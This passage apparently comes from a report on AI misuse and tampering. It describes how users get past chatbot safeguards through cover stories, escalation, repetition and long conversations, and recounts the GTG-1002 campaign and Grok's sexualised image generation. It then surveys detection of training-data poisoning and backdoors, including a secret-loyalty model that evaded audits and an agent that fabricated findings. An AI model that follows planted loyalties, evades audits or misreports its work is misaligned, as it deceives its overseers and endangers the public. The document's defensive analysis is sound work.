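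The 2026 reporting on xAI and ByteDance adds little about compliance. IBTimes UK repeats that xAI introduced 24-hour monitoring and extra review, but describes no test of either. The articles on ByteDance rely on Tian, his former colleagues and the company's statements, and no article describes an independent inspection of who can now alter the company's training code.

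## Users who push a deployed system beyond its intended use

Unlike insiders, ordinary users can't edit a chatbot's weights or system prompt, but they can still get it to produce harmful output because they write much of the text that determines its next answer.

### How unchanged weights give different answers

A language model uses its weights and its context to calculate a probability for every possible next token. The context is all the text the model receives for an answer: the system prompt, the user's messages, the model's own earlier replies, and any documents or search results. A deployed model's weights stay fixed, so if two users get different answers, it is because their contexts differ or because the system picks tokens partly at random.

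Safety training makes a model likely to refuse in contexts that resemble its training examples of harmful requests and likely to help elsewhere, rather than giving it a list of forbidden answers. Many requests fall between the clearly harmful and the clearly harmless. A question about fatal doses is routine from a pharmacist but alarming from someone who has just described a violent quarrel. The right answer therefore depends on clues about who is asking and why, and a user can supply false clues by lying.

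The model can't check a user's stated purpose. If a security consultant and a burglar type the same words, the model receives the same context and computes the same probabilities, so it can't reliably help one and refuse the other. Stricter training would make it refuse both. Telling them apart requires information from outside the conversation, such as a verified account.

A user may ask the model to play one of the many characters it learned to imitate in pretraining, such as a villain. Words that suit the character can then become more likely than words that suit a careful assistant.

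A user who pressures a model over a long conversation relies on the model's own earlier replies. Once the model has answered a mild request, the context shows an assistant that answers such requests, so the model is more likely to answer the next one. A persistent user can escalate in small steps, with no request much worse than the one before.

Users can also get past a model's refusals by chance, just by repeating a request. If a model refuses a certain request 99 times out of 100, someone who sends it in 100 fresh conversations has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of getting at least one answer.

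### Outside the operating envelope

Developers can train and test a model on only a small part of what users will type. Fifty harmful subjects in ten languages, at four conversation lengths and with twenty cover stories, make 40,000 combinations. Safety training carries over to situations that nobody wrote examples for, but the developer has to measure how far. The developer has no such measurements outside the operating envelope, so it has little basis for predicting whether the system will behave well there.

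A deployed system can cause trouble even when no user is hostile. In July 2026, OpenAI described an internal model designed to work on its own for very long periods. During limited, monitored use inside the company, staff saw unwanted behaviour that the existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on this behaviour, strengthened the safeguards and then restored access. It concluded that test conditions "will never perfectly match" actual use.

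A user who wants to provoke a system looks for failures that other people meet by accident. A determined user may therefore find a subject, language or cover story where the system fails often, even if its average failure rate in the developer's tests is low.

### Long conversations

Safeguards are known to weaken as conversations get longer. OpenAI acknowledged this in *Helping people when they need it most*, published in August 2025 after several people had used ChatGPT during acute crises. It said that its safeguards worked more reliably in short, common exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grew. For example, ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentioned intent, but after many messages give an answer that went against its safeguards.

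The conversation does not damage the model itself, and OpenAI did not explain why the safeguards weaken. One possibility is that safety training uses mostly short examples, which would leave long conversations at the edge of what the training covers. Another is that the operator's instructions have less influence as they become a smaller share of the context. A 500-token system prompt makes up half of a 1,000-token context, but only 0.5% of a 100,000-token one.

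Many of the people in these conversations are not trying to provoke unsafe behaviour. Someone in distress who talks to a chatbot for hours is using the product in a way it allows. But a user can exploit the same weakness in long conversations by prolonging one on purpose.

Few measurements have been published. OpenAI gave no failure rate in its statement. The Decoder later reported that, according to OpenAI, an updated GPT-5 was over 95% reliable in longer, more difficult conversations. On other measures, the share of acceptable responses had risen from 77% to 91% for suicide and from 50% to 97% for emotional dependence.

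If the 95% figure describes whole conversations, up to one in 20 goes wrong. If it describes single replies, and failures are independent, a user who receives 20 such replies has up to a 64% chance of at least one bad one. A single figure for long conversations also doesn't show whether refusals weaken as a conversation gets longer. To measure that, a tester would put the same request after one, 20 and 100 harmless messages and compare the refusal rates.

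OpenAI was still working on the problem in May 2026. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announced updates meant to detect risk that emerges gradually from "subtle or evolving cues". Starting a new conversation only partly helps, because it removes the accumulated pressure but also the earlier messages that showed the user was in danger. OpenAI said in 2025 that this was why it was researching ways to keep behaviour consistent across several conversations.

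### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-documented case of users claiming a false purpose. In mid-September 2025, the company detected an operation by a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to target roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

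The operators said they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were using Claude for defensive testing, which is a real profession and involves much of the same work as an attack. They also built software that split each operation into small technical tasks and passed them to separate instances of Claude. Each task looked legitimate by itself, and no instance received the wider plan.

Anthropic estimates that the model carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as the move from scanning a network to breaking into it. In one example, the model worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. But the model often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, so the operators had to check its results. For example, it claimed to have passwords that didn't work and presented public information as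 discoveries.

Each request could pass as routine, but the overall pattern of use exposed the campaign. At its peak, the system made several requests a second, which no human tester could do, and the activity went on long enough to trigger detection. Anthropic investigated for ten days, banning accounts as it found them. It then improved its cyber-focused classifiers (programs that screen for harmful use) and began building systems to give earlier warning.

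The whole account, including the identification of the group, comes from Anthropic. It doesn't say how many requests the model refused, so it's unclear whether the cover story worked at once or after hundreds of failures. That number would help show how much of the result was due to the operators' skill and how much to weak safeguards.

### The Grok image-editing affair

Users needed very little skill to misuse Grok in the affair of January 2026. xAI had launched an image generator in 2025 with a "spicy mode" for adult content. In late December, according to Fortune (2026), Grok began granting large numbers of requests on X to undress people in photographs that others had posted, or to put them in revealing clothes, and the results appeared in public. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes that a picture and a few words were enough, and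 that children were among the victims.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, examined a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok produced over 11 days from 29 December. About 65% were sexualised, and 101 were sexualised images of children (The New York Times, 2026). Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* gives the total for the period as 4.6 million images, from which CCDH estimated that 3 million were sexualised and 23,000 were sexualised images of children. The estimate of 23,000 is extrapolated from only 101 images, and sampling error alone gives it a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, though Vergnolle reports it as "at least" 23,000.

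CCDH did not examine the prompts or the original photographs, or establish whether anyone had consented, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. CCDH's figures cover only what Grok produced, so they can't be used to work out how many requests it refused.

The company held its users responsible. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reports that X's safety account warned in early January that anyone prompting Grok to make illegal content would face consequences. TechRadar quotes Musk as later saying that Grok generates images "only according to user requests" and refuses anything illegal, though "adversarial hacking" of prompts might sometimes do something unexpected.

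X also changed the product, first by limiting image generation to paying subscribers. By mid-January it had blocked all users, including paying subscribers, from using the Grok account on X to edit images of real people into revealing clothing. DW reports that it also stopped Grok from generating such images of real people in places where they are illegal.

Nine reporters then tested the new limits for Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). According to Malwarebytes, a security company, Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 requests (82%), and five days later for 29 of 43 (67%). It did so even when the reporters said the person pictured had not consented. With so few requests, the fall could be due to chance. Rival systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused identical requests.

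Critics blame Grok's design. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) reports that Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies in November 2026. Virginia's attorney general alleges that the companies removed standard safeguards to attract users to a lagging product. SpaceX's AI subsidiary, which now runs Grok, blamed "bad actors" and said it had promptly tightened its protections. The British regulator, Ofcom, had also not resolved its case when it last updated *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) on 14 October.

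### Is a provoked output evidence about the system?

Musk's first point is true of every image generator, since they all make pictures only when asked. A developer can extend it into a general defence that the output reflects the user and not the system, because the user supplied the harmful intention and any system will fail under enough pressure.

Someone who publishes one shocking answer after 500 failed attempts has shown very little about what other users will see. But an output depends on the weights and safeguards as well as on the context. In the Reuters comparison, the same requests produced different results, so the difference must lie in the systems. Developers also treat provoked outputs as evidence about their products. Anthropic improved its classifiers after GTG-1002, and X restricted Grok.

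It is more useful to ask how hard the user had to push, which investigators could measure in several ways. They could count the typical number of messages before the harmful output appears. They could also count how many fresh conversations it takes, which averages 1/p if each succeeds independently with probability p. Finally, they could estimate the share of harmful requests that the system fulfils for ordinary users with no special skill. This estimate should come from a random sample of real conversations, because expert testers are not typical users.

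| Measure | Grok image editing | GTG-1002 |
|---|---|---|
| Turns needed | One short request was often enough | Not published; the operators used a cover story and divided up the work |
| Attempts needed | Few: 82% and then 67% of Reuters' requests succeeded | Not published |
| Success rate among ordinary users | Unknown without the number of refusals, but the volume of images suggests it was high | Unknown |

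On this evidence, most of the misuse of Grok was easy, and it was foreseeable because apps for undressing people in photographs already existed and rival developers had trained or filtered their systems to refuse such requests. "Adversarial hacking" therefore describes it poorly. Even "provocation" is an awkward term when a company advertises a mode for adult content and a one-line request produces an unlawful version of that content. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced an inquiry into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions.

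The GTG-1002 case is closer to effortful provocation, because the group used custom software and a sustained deception that few users would attempt. The case still matters because a state-backed group has the resources for such an effort and can do serious damage if it succeeds. Anthropic had also reported earlier in 2025 on criminals using its models for intrusions, so it could foresee attempts of this general kind, though perhaps not the method.

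Even a low rate of harmful outputs can add up to many of them in a heavily used service. If one request in 10,000 yields a harmful output and a service handles 10 million requests a day, it produces 1,000 harmful outputs a day. A developer should therefore report the volume and severity of the harm alongside the effort needed to cause it.

Most of these measures require the operator's logs, which outsiders rarely have. Replay tests, covered later, can fill part of the gap by running the same conversation again on the same system. This report also discusses later whether a company can defend itself in court by blaming the user. *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that xAI sued a user in July 2026 over images he had allegedly made with Grok, while the plaintiffs in other cases blamed xAI.

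### Controlling who can use what

A model can't tell an honest user from a liar who types the same words, so developers add controls based on who the user is and what the account has done before.

A verified account ties a user to a checked identity, age or employer. If Anthropic had demanded proof that GTG-1002's operators worked for security firms, they would have found it harder to sustain their cover story, although a state could set up a front company or take over a real firm's account. X relied on payment, with the stated aim of preventing anonymous abuse of its image tool. A card number makes a user easier to trace, but it doesn't make the system refuse any requests. The British prime minister's spokesperson, quoted in Fortune (2026) on 9 January, objected that the paywall had turned the creation of unlawful images into "a premium service".

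Verification also has to work as designed. During its investigation, Ofcom found that users who had never proved they were adults could, in certain circumstances, still view some of the pornography behind X's age checks. X fixed this after Ofcom raised it.

Tiered access gives different users different capabilities. OpenAI uses a simple form of this, applying stronger blocks on self-harm content to minors and to people who use ChatGPT without logging in. Other tiers depend on location. Ofcom reported in October 2026 that people with British internet addresses could no longer view, generate or share pornography made with the standalone Grok service's image tools. Location is the weakest basis for a tier because users can route their connections through another country.

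Rate limits cap the number of requests in a given period, which slows repeated attempts at misuse. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, a limit of 20 a day means that success takes five days on average, which gives the developer time to notice. A limit would also have slowed GTG-1002, but it would have slowed honest programmers who run automated agents at high speed too, and the group could have spread its work over more accounts. When misuse succeeds on the first or second request, as it did with Grok, a rate limit does little more than reduce the volume of harm.

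A provider can suspend users after they misuse a system. OpenAI says it aims to revoke access immediately once it confirms a bannable offence, may also ban the person's other accounts and try to block new ones, and reviews appeals. When its systems flag someone who appears to be planning to hurt others, a small team reads the conversation and may refer an imminent threat to the police. Suspension suits cases involving a few determined offenders but works poorly when any user can find the fault.

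All of these controls can burden people with good reasons to ask. Security researchers make the same requests as GTG-1002 and truthfully give the same explanation. A filter strict enough to stop the impostors would also stop many real researchers, even though Anthropic urges security teams to try AI for defence. Anthropic also used Claude to analyse the evidence from the campaign. Verification helps researchers at known institutions more than it helps students, freelancers or people in countries where the developer can't easily check documents.

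People who test safeguards can also be mistaken for abusers, because their work looks like abuse. The Reuters reporters deliberately presented their requests as real abuse. If X had automatically suspended every account that sent such requests, it would have removed the people who were showing that its new limits didn't work. A developer that decides alone who counts as a researcher can also shut out its critics. It could reduce the problem by letting an outside body approve testers and by answering appeals within days.

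How much of this burden is acceptable depends on the capability. Hardly anyone has a legitimate need to undress a stranger in a photograph, so a developer can block that for everyone except approved testers. Finding flaws in computer networks helps both defenders and attackers, so tiered access makes more sense there, with routine work open to all and the riskiest functions reserved for verified users whose activity the developer monitors.

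## Finding tampering in the training data and training records

A developer that still has its training data and logs can look for tampering by screening examples before training, tracing a harmful output back to the examples that contributed to it, and checking whether the recorded training produced the model's weights.

### Screening examples before training

Screening a dataset produces a list of examples to remove or for a person to check. The simplest screens are written rules, such as one that flags any program containing a known unsafe command. An outlier test represents each example as numbers, often taken from a model's internal activity as it processes the example, and flags the examples that differ most from the rest. A developer can also ask a language model whether each example looks malicious.

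None of these approaches worked well on disguised code when Gao, Quan and colleagues tested them in *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026). They studied code-completion models fine-tuned on files, some of which had hidden security flaws. The rules missed flaws that the attacker had rewritten in an unusual form, the language model was ineffective as a judge, and grouping the files by similarity didn't separate the poisoned ones from the clean ones. An attacker can often run the same scanner as the developer and keep rewriting a file until it passes.

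Screening has done better on images paired with text. *TraceGuard* (2026) compares filters on 19 poisoned datasets of mixed media. The filter it proposes caught 98.4% of the poisoned examples on average and wrongly flagged 5.4% of the clean ones. Another filter, which scores how well a caption matches its image, caught 36.5%.

The value of a filter with these error rates depends on how rare the poisoned examples are. In a set of a million examples with 250 poisoned ones, the filter would flag 246 poisoned examples and about 54,000 clean ones. A developer could discard them all without losing much of the data. But only about one in 220 flagged examples would be poisoned, so the developer couldn't treat a flag as evidence against the person who supplied the example.

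Some harmful examples contain nothing suspicious for a filter to find. The number lists in the subliminal learning experiments looked like any other number lists. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which fine-tuning a model on 100 harmless-looking examples, chosen for their effect on the model, weakened its safety training. Attempts to make the model break its rules then succeeded more than 70% of the time, compared with 13% after training on 100 random examples. Many of the chosen examples were lists or mathematics questions. Examples that plant a secret loyalty could be equally hard to recognise, and the next section reports a test of this.

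Screening also misses any tampering that happens after the check. Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) point out in *Poison Forensics* that an attacker can break into the server after the filter has run and before training starts.

### Tracing an output to its training examples

Once a model has produced a harmful output, the investigator can search for the examples that caused it. The most direct test is to remove one example, retrain the model, and see whether the output changes, but this takes a full training run for every example. Influence functions estimate the answer without retraining. As *IF-GUIDE* (2025) explains, they calculate how an output would change if one training example counted very slightly more. In simplified form:

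influence = g(output) · H⁻¹ · g(example)

Here g(output) is a gradient, a list with one number for each weight in the model. It gives the direction to move the weights to make the harmful output more likely, and g(example) gives the direction in which training on the example moves them. If the two directions agree, the example probably contributed to the output. H, the Hessian, is a table that describes how much changing each weight would worsen the model's fit to the training data as a whole.

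Suppose a model has only two weights, and the harmful output has the gradient (3, 1). Example A has the gradient (2, 1) and example B has (−1, 2). Without H, A scores 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7 and B scores −3 + 2 = −1, so A looks responsible. If the first weight resists change ten times as strongly as the second, including H shrinks that weight's contribution to a tenth. A then scores 0.6 + 1 = 1.6 and B scores −0.3 + 2 = 1.7, so B ranks higher.

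For a model with 7 billion weights, the full table H would have 49 quintillion entries. Researchers therefore approximate it or leave it out, and the two-weight example suggests that this can change which examples rank highest.

Influence functions did poorly in early work on poisoning. When Shan and colleagues applied them to a simple backdoor in a small image classifier, less than 69% of the flagged examples were poisoned (precision), and less than 69% of the poisoned examples were flagged (recall). On a larger image set, the calculation had not finished after 15 days on four graphics processors. Shan and colleagues think such methods fail because poisoned examples work as a group, so each one contributes too little to measure.

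Their own method, Poison Forensics, therefore looks for groups of training examples. It needs the model, the training data and one input that the model got wrong. A program sorts the examples into two clusters according to how each affects the weights. To make a copy of the model forget one cluster, it trains the copy to give no preference to any answer on those examples. If the copy is still at least as confident in the wrong answer as the original was, the program rules out that cluster as the cause. It then splits the remaining examples again, and repeats the process until it can rule out no more.

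In tests on image and malware classifiers, this method achieved at least 98.4% precision and 96.8% recall, and took between two minutes and three and a half hours. However, the standard backdoor tests poisoned 10% of the training data, far more than the language model experiments described earlier. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) reports weaker results for the method when the training data is unbalanced.

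The method did much worse when Gao and colleagues tried it on code-completion models. They usually hid 20 poisoned files among 80,000 clean ones, and the method missed between 17% and 89% of the poisoned files, depending on the attack. Their alternative, CodeTracer, missed at most 3%. CodeTracer has a language model describe the unsafe behaviour in the harmful output, retrieves the 500 training files with the most similar code, and has the language model decide which of those files contain the same flaw. Each search cost about 33 cents and took less than a minute.

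CodeTracer compares texts and doesn't measure what the model learned from them, so a programmer who innocently wrote the same flaw could come under suspicion. In one test it wrongly flagged 40 of the 80,000 clean files (0.05%). Because the set contained only 20 poisoned files, about two thirds of the files it flagged were clean. It would probably also fail when the harmful output doesn't resemble the training data, as when a model trained on insecure code praises Nazis.

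*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) improves on influence functions by measuring a model's internal activity instead of its weights. The method records the model's internal state at the end of a request and the direction in which that state would have to change for the model to begin the answer, then looks for training examples with a similar record. The researchers planted backdoors in three models with 7 or 8 billion weights and used each method to pick the 250 most suspicious training examples. At least 99.7% of the examples picked by their method were poisoned, compared with about 5% for standard influence functions.

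The records they compare include the request, so their method may work partly by finding examples that share the trigger. That works when only poisoned examples contain the trigger. If the trigger is an ordinary phrase, the investigator also has to rule out the harmless examples that use it. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) includes such examples in its backdoor test and counts how often a method wrongly attributes the backdoor to them.

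Tracing is harder when the poison shifts an opinion and has no trigger. *f-INE* (2025) describes a model made more negative about Joe Biden by poisoned instructions added to its fine-tuning data. The paper's proposed tracing method accounts for random differences between training runs. It placed just over 60% of the poisoned instructions in the most suspicious fifth of the data, compared with 44% for an older method and 20% expected by chance. Deleting that fifth would still leave more than a third of the poisoned instructions in the data.

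Gradients can sometimes link training examples to outputs on unrelated subjects. Reddy and colleagues studied two models that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code. They compared the gradients of the models' harmful answers with those of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure coding examples. In the Mistral model, a random insecure example scored higher than a random secure one 86.5% of the time. In the Qwen model, the figure was 60.4%, not much better than the 50% expected by chance.

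Their calculation leaves out H and uses only the last four blocks of the model's layers. It can therefore process 939,343 fine-tuning examples in about an hour on eight specialised chips, so a developer can also use it to screen data before training. When they removed the 20% of examples whose gradients were closest to those of unsafe answers, an automated attack on models trained on the rest succeeded up to 22% less often. Screening by a language model helped less. Nobody had poisoned this dataset, so a high score does not prove tampering.

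Researchers have done less to check influence estimates for pretraining. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) retrained small language models on controlled data to test whether high-scoring examples were relevant. On average they were, but they did not always contain the grammar or fact in question. An investigator who reads the highest-scoring examples may therefore see no connection to the output even where one exists.

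A ranking is more useful for choosing which examples to examine than for proving tampering. For models that summarise documents, *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) selects the 20% of examples with the largest influence and then checks their meaning. The strongest confirmation comes from removing the suspected examples, retraining from a clean checkpoint and seeing whether the behaviour disappears. In Gao and colleagues' tests, removing the files that CodeTracer had identified cut the attack's success rate to 3% or less.

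An attacker could also use these methods to frame someone, by staging a harmful output that leads the search to an innocent supplier's data. Shan et al. and Gao et al. recommend that a person review the result before anyone acts on it.

### Checking that the recorded training produced the weights

All of these searches depend on the dataset in the developer's files being the one the model was trained on. A dishonest employee could train on poisoned data and file a clean set in its place.

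In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud propose that the developer give an auditor a training transcript containing the data in the order it was used, the code, the settings and the checkpoints saved during training. The auditor could repeat the whole run and compare the weights, but that would double the computation, and even an honest repeat doesn't match exactly because of small differences between chips.

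They instead use the fact that a model predicts a text unusually well just after training on it. If the transcript lists certain examples between the sixth and seventh checkpoints, the seventh should predict them better than the sixth. The auditor can test this on 1% of the examples, and also look for unusually large jumps in the weights. These checks add about 1.3% to the computation needed for training. When something looks wrong, the auditor repeats that stretch of training. In their main experiment, which saved 18 checkpoints, repeating one stretch would take another 5.6%.

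Choi and colleagues tested this mainly on a model with 124 million weights. Their checks exposed a transcript that joined two separate runs, and consistently detected when the developer had skipped as little as 5% of the listed data. The prediction test missed secretly added data, because the auditor can't test undisclosed examples. Repeating that stretch of training did reveal the added data when it made up 5% of the stretch. The paper plots the results for each type of attack but gives no overall detection rate.

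Planting a backdoor can take far less data than that. Each stretch contained about 490 million tokens, so 5% is roughly 25 million. The 250 documents used to plant the gibberish backdoor contained 420,000 tokens, less than 0.1% of one stretch. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't yet detect inserted backdoors.

*PoTS* (Proof-of-Training-Steps; Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2025) checks individual weight updates. The auditor starts from the same weights as the trainer, repeats the update with the data the trainer declared, and compares the results. To save time, the auditor recalculates only the last layer or last few layers. If the results differ by more than repeats of the same update normally do, the trainer must have used different data or settings.

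In three of the four small models tested, secretly poisoning about 10% of the examples in an update produced a clear difference in the last layer's weights. In the fourth, a Llama model, it took 50%, although checking a few more layers improved the result. The study reports how far apart the weights were, not the share of attacks caught, so it doesn't give a detection rate.

Checking an update was up to three times faster than training on it, so checking every update would add at least a third to the computing time. Checking a random 5% of updates would add under 2% at the fastest checking speed. If checking a poisoned update always exposed it, an auditor using this sample would have a 92% chance (1 − 0.95^50) of catching an attacker who poisoned 50 updates, but only a 5% chance of catching one who poisoned a single update.

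A single training update can plant a crude backdoor. When Seddik and colleagues poisoned a quarter of the examples in one update, the models refused 69% to 88% of harmless requests that contained the trigger. They also refused 14.5% to 46.4% of harmless requests without it, which ordinary testing would reveal.

The method requires the auditor to have the same hardware as the trainer, and errors build up if several updates pass between checks. Seddik and colleagues tested it only in fine-tuning, on models with at most 1.5 billion weights. Both approaches confirm only that the developer used the declared data, so training still passes if that data was already poisoned.

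### Records that show tampering

An ordinary log is only as trustworthy as the people who can edit it. Developers can make later edits visible with a hash, a short value that a program calculates from a file or record. Any change to the contents gives a different hash. In a hash chain, the calculation for each entry also includes the hash of the entry before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), record i)

Here H stands for the hash function and has nothing to do with the Hessian above. To follow a chain by hand, take a toy function that multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds a number standing for the new record, and keeps the last two digits. If the starting value is 50 and the first record is 34, the first hash is 7 × 50 + 34 = 384, or 84. Suppose someone later changes the second record from data version 12 to version 13, which raises its number from 58 to 59:

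| Entry | Record | Number | Original hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Code version 8 loaded | 34 | 84 | 84 |
| 2 | Data version 12 loaded | 58, changed to 59 | 46 | 47 |
| 3 | Learning rate set | 21 | 43 | 50 |
| 4 | Checkpoint saved | 76 | 77 | 26 |

The change alters the second hash and every later one, even though nobody touched the third and fourth records. With the toy function, a forger could easily find another record that gives the same hash. Real functions such as SHA-256 produce such long values that nobody knows a practical way to do this.

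Someone who controls the whole log can still change an entry and recalculate every later hash. The developer therefore has to send the latest hash regularly to someone outside that person's control, such as an auditor. If the auditor holds 77, a log that ends in 26 can't be the original. The person can still rewrite entries made since the last hash was sent, so sending one every hour leaves at most an hour of entries exposed.

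Choi and colleagues also use hashes to stop a developer from inventing a false dataset after training. They calculate a hash of the entire dataset and use it to set the model's starting weights and the order of the examples. Changing one character in one example would produce a completely different order, which wouldn't match the checkpoints. This works only if the developer has all the data before training starts, so it doesn't suit reinforcement learning.

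### Signed datasets and model files

A digital signature also identifies who vouched for a file. A data supplier can sign the hash of a dataset on delivery, and the developer can check the signature again just before training. This check detects changes made in the gap between screening and training that Shan and colleagues describe. For datasets that list web addresses, the publisher can include a hash of each page. The developer can then reject pages that have changed since the publisher saw them, but this will also exclude many pages that their owners edited for innocent reasons.

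The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, released a specification for signing AI models in 2025. The publisher's software calculates a hash for each of the model's files and signs the list of hashes. A company that downloads the model can then detect a replaced weights file or an altered configuration. Under SLSA, a framework for ordinary software, the system that builds a program signs a statement of the source code and steps it used. A training system could sign a similar statement naming the data, code and settings used to produce a set of weights.

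As with signed code, a valid signature doesn't show that the contents were clean. Separate signatures on a dataset and a model also don't prove that the model came from that dataset. The auditor still needs a signed statement from a trusted training system, or a check like those Choi and colleagues propose, to show this.

### What a training log must hold

To trace a harmful behaviour to its source, an investigator needs at least these records:

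| Record | What the investigator can do with it |
|---|---|
| Data versions, with hashes, suppliers, filters and the order of use | Trace suspicious examples to whoever supplied them |
| Code version, including the software libraries on each machine | Find changes outside the project's own code |
| Configuration, including random seeds and hardware | Repeat part of the training and compare the weights |
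| The person who made each change and the person who approved it | Tell authorised changes from unauthorised ones |
| Checkpoints, with hashes | Find out when a behaviour appeared and restart from before it |

Libraries belong in the log because a record of the project's code alone would not have shown the altered library reported at ByteDance. Suppliers belong there too because a search such as Poison Forensics identifies examples but not who supplied them. Shan and colleagues note that blaming anyone for those examples requires reliable records of where they came from, and in 2022 they considered keeping such records an unsolved problem.

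Checkpoints can greatly reduce the amount of data to search. With 18 of them, an investigator who knows the trigger can test the middle one, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on, and find the stretch of training where the behaviour appeared in at most five tests. This assumes that the behaviour persisted once it appeared. The poisoned data may also have started before that stretch, as it had with the gibberish backdoor.

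A developer may have to keep some of these records by law, as a later section explains. But even a complete and unaltered log can't show that a change was harmful if the change went through the proper process. If a reviewer approves a poisoned dataset because it looks harmless, or because the reviewer is part of the plot, the log records a normal approval. The log also shows only which account made a change, and someone other than the owner may have used that account with a stolen password.

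A log also cannot reveal poison that was in the data before the developer collected it. If a crawler saves a page with a poisoned comment, the log records the page's address, date and hash, and every later check confirms that nobody has altered the saved page. A company that builds on published weights has even less to check, because its log begins when it downloads them. Unless the publisher shares its training records, the company can look for earlier tampering only in the model itself.

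## Finding planted behaviour in a finished model

An examiner without the training data has to find either an input that triggers the planted behaviour or a trace of it inside the model. In a black-box audit, the examiner can only send requests and read the answers, while a white-box audit also gives access to the model's weights and internal activity. The best-placed examiner also has a clean earlier version of the model for comparison.

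Trying inputs one by one is impractical for all but the shortest triggers. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^15 different three-token phrases, and testing a million every second would take more than 30 years, so every practical method has to narrow the search.

### Outputs alone

One method that needs few resources is to send each of the model's answers back to it as the next request. Hasan and Hossain (2026) did this up to ten times in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*. They expected the text to drift towards the model's fine-tuning data, which might include the trigger.

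Researchers planted backdoors in six open models with 3 to 15 billion weights. They then ran 20 chains on each model, starting from ordinary requests, such as one for a coffee recipe, and feeding the model's answers back to it. The chains exposed backdoors in five of the six models, but only 19.2% of them succeeded, so an examiner needs several starting points. Repeating the same request without feeding back the answers worked for only one of the 120 pairs of model and request. The chains also produced two false alarms. Stopping after four steps avoided both and still caught all five models.

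These backdoors were easy to recognise because they printed openly malicious text. An examiner might not notice a slight political slant in a single answer.

Some services also reveal the probability of each token, which lets an examiner look for the planted reply instead of the trigger. Hasan and Hossain describe BAIT, a 2025 method that starts from each token in the vocabulary and follows the most probable continuation across many harmless requests. If "I" is followed by "hate" and then "you" whatever the request, the model may have a planted reply. In tests on 153 models, BAIT distinguished the backdoored ones from the clean ones almost perfectly. But an attacker can evade it by training the model to use parts of the reply in harmless answers, and some planted behaviours have no fixed reply.

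### A secret loyalty that audits missed

A secret loyalty is a planted tendency to covertly advance the interests of a particular person or group. For *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built what they describe as the first test models with a narrow secret loyalty. They fine-tuned versions of the open model Qwen-2.5-Instruct with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights. When a user expressed extreme views that, if acted on, would benefit a certain politician, the models encouraged the user to act, even through violence or sabotage. Otherwise they behaved like ordinary assistants.

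In many of the 60,237 training conversations, the model refused because the user didn't hold such views or because the conversation was about another politician. On 200 new conversations that met the condition, the models showed the loyalty in 70.0%, 69.5% and 70.0%, from smallest to largest. They showed it in at most 2.5% of similar conversations that didn't meet the condition and at most 1% of conversations about other politicians. A 7-billion-weight model trained without the refusals was much less selective, showing the loyalty in 22% of the similar conversations and 19% of those about other politicians.

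Lamerton and Roger then audited the models with five static methods, which use prompts written in advance. They questioned the model directly, wrote the start of its answer, wrote the start of its private reasoning, had it continue text outside the chat format, or let it write both sides of a conversation. Each method produced 30 outputs per model at each level of auditor knowledge:

| Level | What the auditor knew | Detection rate of the static methods |
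|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| 2 | Models can also have secret loyalties | 0% |
| 3 | Level 2, plus the condition that activates this loyalty | 0% |
| 4 | Level 2, plus the politician's name | 0% to 17%, depending on method and model |
| 5 | Both the condition and the politician | Not treated as a real audit, since the auditor already knew the answer |

Zero successes in 30 outputs make a high success rate unlikely but can't rule out a low one. A method that worked one time in ten would have had a 96% chance of succeeding at least once. Auditors at level 3 probably failed because they didn't know which politician the user's extreme views had to favour.

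Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an automated tool in which one model audits another through whole conversations. The loyalty never appeared in these conversations at the first three levels. At level 5 it appeared in 40% to 50% of them, but the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers 70% of the time before any loyalty training. An auditor who saw such answers and didn't test a copy without that training could easily conclude, wrongly, that a model had been trained to be loyal.

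Checking a specific suspicion worked better. When Lamerton and Roger repeated the static audit of the 7-billion-weight model at level 5 with four other politicians' names, the apparent loyalty rate was 4% to 8%, compared with 18% for the politician the model was loyal to. An auditor could run the same comparison on a list of suspects, but testing 100 politicians under 50 possible conditions, with 20 conversations for each pair, would take 100,000 conversations.

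The planted loyalty was unreliable in conversations unlike its training data, which may explain some of the failures. Lamerton and Roger expect that an attacker with better data could fix this. The loyalty was also much harder to plant than an ordinary backdoor. The 7-billion-weight model learned such a backdoor within 896 training examples, after which it declared its love for the politician every time a fixed phrase appeared.

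### Monitoring the loyalty's training data

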